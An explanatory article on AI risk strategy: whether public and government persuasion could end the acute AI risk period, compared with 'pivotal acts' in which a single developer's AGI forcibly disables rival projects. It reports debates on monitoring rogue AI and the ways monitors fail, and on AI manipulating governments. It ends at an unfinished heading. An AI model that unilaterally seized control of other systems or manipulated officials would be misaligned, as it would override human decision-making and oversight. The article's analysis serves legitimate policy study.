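# Could winning public and government support end the acute AI risk period?

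## What ending the acute risk period would require

The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an artificial intelligence that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Researchers who study catastrophic risk use the term to separate the immediate danger from the longer-term question of what to do with advanced AI once humanity can build it safely. Many of them expect the danger to come from artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. They disagree about what would end the period. Some put their hope in public and political support for an enforced, worldwide halt to building more capable AI. Others think that even very wide support would leave the hardest part undone.

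Suppose that a persuasion campaign, run by people or by AI systems, succeeds completely. Within a year, most citizens of every large country and all of their heads of government accept that building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone. The data centres and the engineers' knowledge would still exist, and a laboratory that wanted to train a larger model still could. Safety would depend on what the newly convinced people did next, what they could enforce, and how long they kept it up.

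### Where the term comes from

The phrase "acute risk period" goes back at least to a December 2017 fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking how each step would most likely come about. It concluded that a good future would need a stable period in which decision-makers could improve their judgement and fully solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. The acute risk period would have to end first, because people who make irreversible choices under severe time pressure are likely to make catastrophic mistakes.

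Reasoning further back from the end of the period, MIRI expected that reaching it would take some new risk-mitigating technology. It thought the most likely source was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad competence across many kinds of task, which a careful project would use to solve a few concrete engineering problems. None of these steps involved winning anyone's support. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up to the appeal, explained that this was a description of what would probably have happened in the world if things went well, not MIRI's plan for itself. In a footnote to the appeal, MIRI added that other, less likely paths also deserved some resources. By 2024 MIRI's own emphasis had changed considerably. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* expected policy and communications to take priority over research, and one of its aims was to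 make an international agreement among the major governments more likely.

The phrase is also used more broadly. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, covers every means of destroying civilisation, including nuclear war, and ends the period when humanity has spread so far that no single act could destroy everyone. No AI policy could achieve that by itself. The argument about persuasion concerns only the danger from AI.

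Even in the narrow sense, "reliably" sets a high standard. Suppose twenty organisations could build a catastrophic AI, and persuasion alone had reduced each one's chance of going ahead to 1 per cent a year. If they chose independently, the chance that all twenty would abstain is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, for one year and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, for ten years. These figures are invented, and real organisations watch one another, but wherever one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, even very widespread agreement can fail to end the period.

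### Pivotal acts, outcomes and processes

A pivotal act is a single large action by one actor that takes humanity off a dangerous path. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes the version supporters usually have in mind, in which a team that has built an aligned AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project, by force though perhaps without violence.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry calls this a "guarded" definition, one that people should resist stretching, because people can argue that almost any worthy project has some remote bearing on the fate of the world. However, many people picked the term up from context in 2020 and 2021 and never read the definition, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something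 specific*.

Arbital explains the threshold with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary, but a few are aces, which stand for good (red) or bad (black) superintelligences. The dealer continues until an ace turns up or another card stops the game. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would be pivotal, and so would a card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 per cent would not be pivotal. Nor would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, though it would be very welcome.

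Most persuasion fails this test. A campaign that leaves voters somewhat more worried only slows AI development a little. Arbital gives "friendliness of nations toward each other" as an example of a vague common good that can make nearly any project sound relevant. A campaign that led to a permanent, enforced halt would pass. Yet Arbital classes even a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technology as a borderline case. It does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that such a government holds off the danger only for as long as it survives and keeps watching.

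A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act done with an AI too weak to be dangerous itself. The best-known candidate is a form of persuasion. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone improving public debate by letting the language model GPT-4 loose on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments about everything. He raised the idea in order to dismiss it. He holds that no weak pivotal act exists, because anything able to stop all other AI projects is too powerful for weakness to keep it safe.

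*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) distinguishes a pivotal outcome, the safer state of the world that a pivotal act aims at, from the means of reaching it. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One institution imposing this system on everyone would be a pivotal act. A pivotal process would produce the outcome through many steps by many institutions, such as several states and companies each designing, building or installing part of the system. Critch prefers the process because he considers it safer and more practical, and he leaves aside whether this particular outcome would be enough.

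Persuasion has features of both a single act and a process. One organisation, or one AI, might do all the convincing, but legislatures, inspectorates and armed forces would have to carry out the halt. A persuasion campaign is therefore more accurately described as an attempt to start a pivotal process, and its success depends on whether the rest of the process follows.

### Why persuasion came up at all

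The appeal of persuasion comes from a problem in the design of limited AI, meaning systems that developers confine to a narrow range of abilities. Arbital describes the problem as finding a pivotal act such that an AI able to do it, and little else, would be much safer to build. This is hard because the restrictions that make an AI safer also tend to make it less useful. Arbital gives the example of an AI restricted to outputting proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which a machine verifies and then discards. Such a system is about as safe as an AI can be, but there is no obvious way to save the world with it. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI builds molecular machinery, scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers could then do centuries of alignment work in what would be a short time for everyone else. This would be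 pivotal, but an AI with that much engineering ability is dangerous if its developers have made any serious mistake.

Persuasion seems to fall between the two. It requires words, which language models already produce. The AI does not need to use laboratory equipment or weapons, and people, who can still disagree, carry out whatever follows. Developers would also have less to get right. *Two clarifications* argues for building only the bare minimum because every extra capability that developers have to align adds difficulty and more points of failure. Persuasion also does not strictly need AI, since people can begin with the skill at arguing they already have.

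If an AI runs the campaign, its persuasive ability must fall within a narrow range. It must be better than human advocates, or there is no reason to wait for it, but not so persuasive that it becomes a danger itself. An AI that could persuade every government to adopt a policy they had all rejected could presumably persuade them to adopt others. A campaign run by people avoids this danger, but its opponents can argue and lobby too.

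### The chain from persuasion to safety

Between a successful campaign and the end of the acute risk period lie seven conditions.

1. People believe that the risk is real, and they believe in the relevant risk. Someone whose main worry about AI is unemployment among lorry drivers may want retraining schemes or a tax, and has no particular reason to want a halt.

2. They rank it above other aims. AI also promises economic growth, medical advances and military strength, and a halt gives up some of each.

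3. Leaders choose to stop. They have to turn the conviction into law against the resistance of companies and ministries that stand to lose by it. A slowdown, which only lowers the pace of development, does not meet this condition.

4. Rivals stop too. A unilateral pause binds one actor and leaves everyone else free to build.

5. Outsiders can check compliance. The term for this is verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Without it, each side has to take the other's word about work that happens indoors.

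6. Someone stops violators. A holdout, a state or group that stays outside the agreement or secretly breaks it, can undo the restraint of all the rest. When Critch proposed his immune system, Yudkowsky replied underneath the post by asking what violence its builders would inflict on countries that refused to submit their computers for monitoring. Any halt has to answer the same question, including one with broad popular support.

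7. The halt lasts until developers can build advanced AI safely, or until something else reliably prevents the catastrophic kind. Yudkowsky maintains that joint restraint by the powerful actors only delays the deadline.

The plan fails if any of the seven links breaks. Its chance of success is the chance that the first link holds, times the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on, so good odds at every step can still multiply out to poor odds overall. For example, seven steps at 90 per cent each come to about 48 per cent. This arithmetic can also make the odds look too low, because the links support one another. Evidence strong enough to convince one government will probably reach its rival as well, and frightened governments will pay for inspectors and accept intrusion they would otherwise refuse. The later probabilities should therefore be high if the earlier links hold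 firmly, and much of the dispute between the two camps is about how high.

Persuasion can directly influence beliefs, priorities and leaders' choices, at home and abroad, but it cannot by itself reveal a hidden data centre or disarm the people who run it.

### Training compute and chips

Most proposals for checking and enforcing a halt work through the hardware. To train an AI model, a developer runs an enormous number of simple calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it performs well on the training data. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models a common rule of thumb is

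C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 475 years for the job. Ten thousand such chips would need between two and three weeks.

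Chips are the usual point of control because they are easier to track than algorithms or data, which anyone can easily copy and carry across a border undetected. Ten thousand chips fill a building, draw power on an industrial scale and come from a very small number of manufacturers, so governments can in principle count them and track where they go. Governments can also base rules on the computation that chips perform, such as a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the compute used to train any one model.

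An obvious weakness of the approach is that, as Yudkowsky puts it, "GPUs are everywhere" (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use for training). He adds that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a cap that is safe in one year may be too loose a few years later.

### What "persuaded" can mean

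People on both sides of the argument speak of persuading the public or persuading governments, and the word covers three different states of mind.

Support can mean only that a person believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. A minister who tells a pollster so meets this standard, but may approve a new data centre the same afternoon without sensing a contradiction, because the belief is one among hundreds and nothing in the day's work requires the minister to consider it.

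Giving the belief priority is harder because it means accepting losses, such as lower growth, a conflict with a powerful industry, or an election fought on an unfamiliar subject. Surveys measure willingness to accept such losses less easily than belief, since respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a statement.

Another element is willingness to act regardless of what rivals do. A leader may believe in the danger and rank it above everything else, yet refuse to stop alone because he or she expects a rival to build the same system a few months later with less care. This leader's support is conditional on rivals stopping too. If both sides offer only conditional support, they face an assurance problem, in which each prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it trusts the other to do the same.

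A campaign can win over countries one at a time if their leaders are willing to stop regardless of what rivals do. But if leaders will stop only when their rivals also stop and compliance can be verified, the countries' decisions and the means of verification have to come together at about the same time, or no country stops. A campaign could then convince every leader of the danger without getting any of them to stop.

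## The case that persuasion is the missing piece

Advocates of persuasion think such a deadlock is unlikely. In their view, governments compete over AI because they misjudge what they are competing for, and a leader who understood the danger would want to stop whatever the other side did. Some of them add that the main alternative, a pivotal act by a single AI developer, would make the world more dangerous long before anyone carried it out.

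### Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch made that second argument in April 2022. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* he asks readers to imagine running an institution that plans to use AGI to force every other AGI project to close. The plan affects the institution for years before any AGI exists. The institution has to recruit people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and they find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other laboratories. As the staff grows, colleagues know one another less well, and a new employee with conventional opinions starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves.

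Rival laboratories react too, because employees change jobs and talk, and the rivals learn that one laboratory is prepared to break into their systems or destroy their hardware. They may fear for their physical safety, since a raid on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Each laboratory then has more reason to reach AGI first and to take risks on the way. The intention alone causes these effects, and Critch thinks advocates of pivotal acts leave them out when they weigh the act's benefits.

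His list of forcible methods includes "social sabotage", in which a laboratory has its AI generate mass media campaigns that get competitors shut down by legal means. An AI-run persuasion campaign can therefore fall under his objection even though it uses only words. He favours instead showing evidence openly to people who can reject it.

Critch develops this alternative in reply to an argument he says he has heard from dozens of people. They believe that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would write "the world allows" instead of "the group allows", but he rejects the conclusion. He argues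 that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and who can then help with regulation. He agrees that humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he does not want AGI developers to build that capability.

To build the "AI immune system" described in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a single institution acting alone would have to place pulse emitters in every country, including countries that objected. In a distributed process, each government could install them on its own territory under its own laws. Critch thinks this process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. It also gives early adopters a chance to find faults before others follow.

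He argues that the process is also easier, although he grants that involving more actors makes coordination harder. Nobody would keep alarming others by trying to change the whole world alone, and no laboratory would have to staff itself with people who think like "villains", a term he takes from the researcher John Wentworth. But he does not claim that humanity will succeed through such a process.

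One commenter on the post asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI were in China or Russia. Unlike the act, the process addresses this, because emitters in China would belong to China. But the leaders of China, and of every other country with enough hardware to matter, would first have to want them. Critch expects much of this persuasion to come from demonstrations, but says little about how they would persuade. A commenter on the earlier post called this the biggest crux. People who think institutions such as the United Nations can be persuaded mostly do not favour unilateral acts, while those who favour such acts see no way to make the United Nations care.

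Another reader described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. An unlimited amount of either would be enough, but any realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. If that is right, every government that joins willingly reduces what an AI would have to do by force, so the AI could be less powerful and therefore easier to make safe.

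### Why belief might remove the motive to race

The main reason to expect governments to join willingly is self-interest. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner is better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to working out how to align or control it.

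Suppose a president fully accepts that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, building it first would change only when everyone dies and which country is responsible. If the rival is not going to build it, building it would kill people who would otherwise have lived. The president gains nothing by winning in either case. Climate policy is different, because a country that keeps burning coal while others cut back gets cheap energy and still benefits from their restraint. A country that secretly built a superintelligence while others abstained would die with them. A leader who sees the matter this way would therefore support stopping without first needing a promise from the other side.

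Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, state the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they argue that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children will sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it. They think that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom believed this, and announced that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. A campaign could then concentrate on persuading the strongest governments and rely on deterrence for the rest.

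The same reasoning appears outside MIRI's circle. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, in the magazine Persuasion, argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors who put survival first. They argue that on those assumptions a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. War becomes more likely because a state that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has a reason to attack before then. A campaign might therefore use the prospect of war to persuade a leader who doubts that AI would kill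 everyone.

The self-interest argument does not cover AI systems just below superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty grants that AI capabilities bring real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals. A leader could be certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still want the most capable system short of it, for the economy or the army. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level begins, and two such leaders could compete all the way up to it, each intending to stop in time. To stop earlier, they would have to believe that getting close to that level is also dangerous, and give up some systems that would have been safe.

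### Technologies that countries have given up

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments stop useful technologies all the time, contrary to the common objection that nobody can. Private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States strictly regulates new drugs, medical devices, housing construction, nuclear power and dozens of other industries, and every state requires hair stylists to pass a licensing exam. Yudkowsky and Soares dislike much of this regulation. They believe that the Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. But they cite these cases as proof that governments can hold a technology back, whether or not they do so wisely.

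Most of the examples are of slowdowns within one country. American regulation did not keep France or China from building reactors, and licensing hairdressers gives no advantage to rival countries that don't. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to a worldwide halt. They also provide a test of a stronger claim sometimes made in this debate, that countries have given up dangerous but profitable inventions without secretly pursuing them.

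Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it came into force in 1970, and in that time all but a handful have honestly refrained from building nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and Sweden have had the industry to build a bomb for decades but have not built one. South Africa built several and dismantled them. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the treaty let five established nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

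The world has survived those exceptions because another nuclear-armed state is dangerous but not fatal in itself. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, one successful secret programme would be enough to kill everyone, so a halt with the same record would fail. The difference in motives, however, favours their case. The countries that went without nuclear weapons did not think owning one would kill them, and several relied on an ally's weapons for protection. A government that believed the claim in the book's title would have a stronger reason to abstain than any of them had.

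Opinion can also hold a technology back through social norms. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of an oil executive who pays to spray aerosols into the upper atmosphere to reduce global warming and protect his business. Most people would see him as a Bond villain. AI Impacts finds that such norms can sometimes restrain even valuable technologies, but warns that governments and companies will do things widely seen as unethical if they think they can get away with it, for example by acting in secret. The group also considers public support for current nuclear safety rules gravely mistaken. If so, the public can stop a technology for bad reasons, and a campaign could have an effect without giving everyone an accurate understanding of AI, though the people who decide what to ban would need one.

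Yudkowsky and Soares try to make the choice easier by keeping the ban narrow. Under their proposal, people could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and developers of medical AI would get exceptions as long as their systems were overseen and did not become dangerously general. Few people own dozens of top-end AI chips, so most would hardly notice the change. Companies that have borrowed to build data centres would notice, and they would be among the best-funded opponents of any campaign.

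### MIRI's turn to persuasion

Until 2023, MIRI saw more hope in a technical solution based on aligned AI than in an international agreement, which it thought would be obviously difficult. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives two reasons it changed its mind. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. People outside the field also responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had thought they would.

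In March 2023, Yudkowsky responded in *TIME* magazine to an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not expect policymakers to go that far unless they realised that business as usual would kill their own children. The article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Later that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that same year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

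These signs made MIRI only relatively hopeful. It called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and pursued them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* described the aim as agreements to stop frontier AI development long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward".

In the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) says it wants policymakers to understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone. It expects them to pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand this. MIRI avoids ordinary political bargaining, in which legislators trade small concessions to build coalitions, because it fears that such compromises would leave a law meant to keep humanity alive too weak to work.

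That phrase contains two claims. The "only if" half means that lobbying cannot get an adequate law from people who do not believe in the danger. This is plausible for such a costly measure, although governments have occasionally passed drastic laws for mixed reasons. The "if" half means that once leaders are convinced, the agreements, inspections and action against violators will follow. Together, the two claims make recognition of the danger the bottleneck of the whole strategy. Critics of persuasion can agree that belief is necessary but deny that it is sufficient.

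Because of this strategy, MIRI mainly addresses policymakers and their staff, and then the advisers they trust, especially those with experience in national security. It also wants to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please their constituents. MIRI speaks bluntly on purpose, because its staff doubt that a softened message could motivate such a drastic step. They have noticed that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with them in private but soften the message in public.

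MIRI also decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because other groups were already doing so and because it believes the abilities that worry it most cannot be demonstrated until it is too late. Critch, by contrast, expected demonstrations to win over sceptical outsiders. If MIRI is right, a minister who wants to see the danger before acting will not see it in time, so persuasion has to rely largely on argument. MIRI does welcome other people's demonstrations of earlier warning signs, which might partly persuade such a minister. In a footnote to the mission update, MIRI staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the emphasis on public messaging. She thought the field lacked technically grounded arguments for scientific advisers, regulators and laboratory leaders more than it lacked philosophical arguments for the public.

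The 2024 communications plan included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference, and both appeared in 2025. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty that would limit AI training and put large clusters of chips under international monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of Congress had been asking for concrete proposals. They describe the text as meant for "a world where world leaders have woken up" and do not expect anyone to adopt it tomorrow. They think ratification might not be so hard once leaders are more aware of the danger.

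MIRI answers the objection that states lack the political will by arguing that political will for a policy often appears suddenly. A crisis or near miss, a popular movement, or a better understanding among policymakers could create it. MIRI also sketches how the United States and China might reach an agreement in stages. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Later they would notify each other of major training runs and jointly test inspection methods. They would agree on binding limits, which other countries could join, only after these steps.

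The early stages require much less than full belief that AI could cause extinction, since two governments might exchange warnings about training runs merely to avoid misunderstandings. These stages matter because leaders could become convinced suddenly, for example after an accident, and could act at once if they already had inspectors and a list of data centres. MIRI asks governments for the same reason to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to.

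### What the campaign groups do

MIRI leaves protests and grass-roots organising to others. PauseAI, an international volunteer movement that began in 2023, holds demonstrations and encourages supporters to lobby their representatives for a treaty to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, a nonprofit that began its campaign in Britain, works mainly through meetings with legislators. Under its *Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners first design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from ministers and civil servants to journalists, and ask them to take a position.

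The plan rests on a diagnosis that ControlAI (2026) calls the "awareness gap". International action would take money, diplomatic leverage and years of attention from capable people, and ControlAI believes countries will commit these resources only if they genuinely understand the risk. They would also need that understanding to stay vigilant when the economy or the government changes. Once enough countries take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war, the group expects them to pass national bans, sign agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and enforce these with inspections and sanctions.

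ControlAI reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, with a team of fewer than fifteen people over the preceding year. More than 110 British lawmakers, about half of those it has met, have supported its campaign. Its work led to two debates in the House of Lords, and more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to their representatives. In March 2026 a member of its British coalition proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in a catastrophic emergency, a power much like MIRI's off switch. In the United States, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

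These are the group's own figures, and the success rate probably overstates how persuasive the message is, since lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore the invitation. The two Houses of Parliament have over 1,400 members, so fewer than one in ten have signed up. Still, this is fast progress for a small team on a subject that many of the lawmakers had never heard of. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the group's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, taking into account staffing and each campaign's starting advantages. Such comparisons measure how well a group gathers supporters, but the awareness gap concerns how deeply those supporters are convinced, which is much harder to measure.

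### How strong the belief has to be

The British lawmakers in ControlAI's coalition recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. But a minister could agree and still want to race, reasoning that a Chinese superintelligence would threaten Britain and so the Americans should build one first. Even taking the danger as seriously as nuclear war might not be enough to prevent a race. American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war and still built tens of thousands of warheads, because warheads were useful to their owners as long as nobody fired them.

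The self-interest argument works only if leaders believe something more specific, that a superintelligence built with present methods would escape its builder's control, however careful the builder, and then kill everyone, including the builder's own people. A leader who thinks that only careless developers will fail has a reason to build it before they do. One who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may consider the potential benefits worth the risk, especially if a rival seems ready to take it anyway.

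The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, argues more bleakly that states would keep racing even if catastrophe were probable. Everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy, so each state accepts that risk and fears certain defeat more. Because this reasoning depends on there being a prize, it fails for a leader who is convinced that the winner dies too, but it persuades nearly everyone who thinks the winner has a fair chance of surviving.

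Advocates therefore have to convince leaders of the strong claim, which experts disagree about. MIRI does not expect to convince a supermajority of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and does not think it needs to. But a president who hears MIRI's case will probably ask some of those experts for a second opinion. If they say the danger is real but a careful laboratory could manage it, the president may end up both worried about AI and determined to build it first.

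## The case that persuasion cannot replace a pivotal act

Even if the president sided with MIRI and wanted AI development to stop, he or she would have no authority over laboratories abroad, and some of the people running them would remain unconvinced. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that stopping every such project takes more power than any safe AI could supply, and that an AI that was merely good at arguing would fall far short. Yet he now campaigns for a worldwide ban, which governments will adopt only if someone persuades them. Whether these positions are consistent depends on what his earlier argument rules out.

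### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak pivotal act exists

Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too, and that weaker and weaker organisations would follow. A developer therefore gains nothing by building a harmless AI and stopping there. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is safe to own but does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

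From there, his case against weak pivotal acts runs roughly as follows.

1. The world stays safe only if something prevents every other project from building a dangerous AI, including projects whose leaders resist.

2. Preventing all of them takes a great deal of power.

3. An AI that is safe merely because it is weak does not have that much power.

4. If the task needed no more power than people already have, they could do it now without waiting for AI. They cannot, because the people who would resist are about as capable as they are.

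5. So there is no task that would stop every other project, that people cannot do unaided, and that a harmlessly weak AI could do for them.

Let H be what people can achieve unaided, S the most an AI can achieve while still weak enough to be safe, and R what it takes to stop every other project. A weak pivotal act requires H < R ≤ S. Yudkowsky thinks R is larger than both H and S. The notation puts very different abilities on one scale, so it leaves out the possibility of an AI that is strong in one harmless respect and weak in all others. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could build one, because the best methods for solving one problem usually solve others too. He says, for example, that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones.

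He illustrates the size of R with the example "burn all GPUs". He calls this a mild overestimate of the power required and says he does not advocate it. Microscopic machines would have to hunt down every GPU on Earth in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly difficult to align. He expects every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider acceptable to discuss, so he picked one he could honestly disown.

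He supports the conclusion partly on principle, because he sees no reason why a weak pivotal act should exist, and partly by reporting that people have looked for one and failed. In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more cautious claim that all *known* pivotal acts require a powerful AGI. This version is easier to defend, but a failed search by a fairly small group is limited evidence, particularly about politics, which few of them had studied.

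### Why better arguments would not be enough

Yudkowsky thought a Twitter campaign by GPT-4 would be "cool", but he objected that Facebook AI Research, whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety, would carry on and destroy the world six months later. Even if the campaign stopped that laboratory, he argued, an open-source group would destroy the world within a year. A campaign can greatly improve the average quality of opinion without persuading the most resistant developer, and the time left to prevent a catastrophe depends on that developer.

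He would not expect a more persuasive AI to solve the problem either. He counts as already dangerous any AI that can exchange messages with humans and is smart enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery". An AI able to win over every government would probably meet both conditions. In an online discussion that year, one participant suggested AGI-driven propaganda as a pivotal act that might not anger governments. Another replied that this would in effect make the AI's developers a world government.

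### The exchange with Critch

Andrew Critch quotes the core of this argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and says he believes it is correct, but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that if anything strong enough to stop every other project is unsafe, nobody should encourage one institution to attempt it alone. This is much of why he prefers a pivotal process.

Yudkowsky replied that a plan can easily sound less frightening when its author leaves the details vague. He asked what Critch meant by an internet that was "way more secure", and whether AGIs with superhuman skill in security would have to rewrite its software. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the electromagnetic pulse emitters would monitor every computer, and whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He also asked who would control the drones, and whether the dictatorship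 was sure to stay friendly to its citizens. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are. Until Critch was equally specific, he argued, nobody could tell whether the alternative was less scary.

No government could employ enough people to monitor every computer, so computers would have to do most of the monitoring. One commenter described four ways they could do it and thought all of them were bad. An imprecise detector that reacts quickly would shut down everything, while an imprecise one that reacts slowly would miss a rogue AI. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to be right from the start about AI systems that did not yet exist. If its owners do update it, a rogue AI could attack the people who write the updates. Another commenter, with a career in hardware and software systems, thought engineers could use isolated machines, encrypted alerts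 and human review to protect the monitor from hacking better than most people supposed, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any recognisable behaviour. A false alarm could be disastrous if the response was to fire a missile into another country.

Persuasion can reduce the number of countries that refuse to take part, but a complete plan has to cover what happens to the last country that refuses. Yudkowsky's reply exposes this omission, though "dictatorship" is an unfair description of a system that each state would install for itself. Critch had also offered that system only as a simplified example.

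In another exchange, Yudkowsky called Critch's idea of an emergency capability to destroy hardware obviously impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be far simpler. Such research studies viruses by giving them new abilities, which sometimes makes them more dangerous, and the world had just been through a pandemic. The United States restricted federal funding for some of this work in 2014 and again in 2025, but there is no worldwide ban. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because hardly anyone believes the research would kill all humans, and its defenders claim it helps prevent pandemics.

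Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, also took a discouraging lesson from COVID. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that in 2019 he was "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and that the pandemic lowered his confidence. He thinks even a consensus about the danger of AI might lead to a totally unproductive response. Refraining from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

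Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. He argued that a plan with many steps and participants has more points at which it can fail, and that its complexity can hide that none of its steps saves the world. He also distinguished policies that are unlikely to *cause* a bad outcome from policies that are unlikely to be *followed* by one. For example, American regulators held back COVID tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from faulty tests, but much more harm followed because people went untested. Bensinger feared that laboratories that refused on principle to attempt a pivotal act would make the same mistake.

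He gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be what saves it. A critic in the same thread gave the same range for pivotal acts. Neither had data to support the figure. The critic traced the disagreement to earlier assumptions about whether AI will change the world suddenly or through many small shifts, and about how likely catastrophe is by default, which matters because someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe has little to lose from a drastic gamble.

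### Frightened governments might build their own AI

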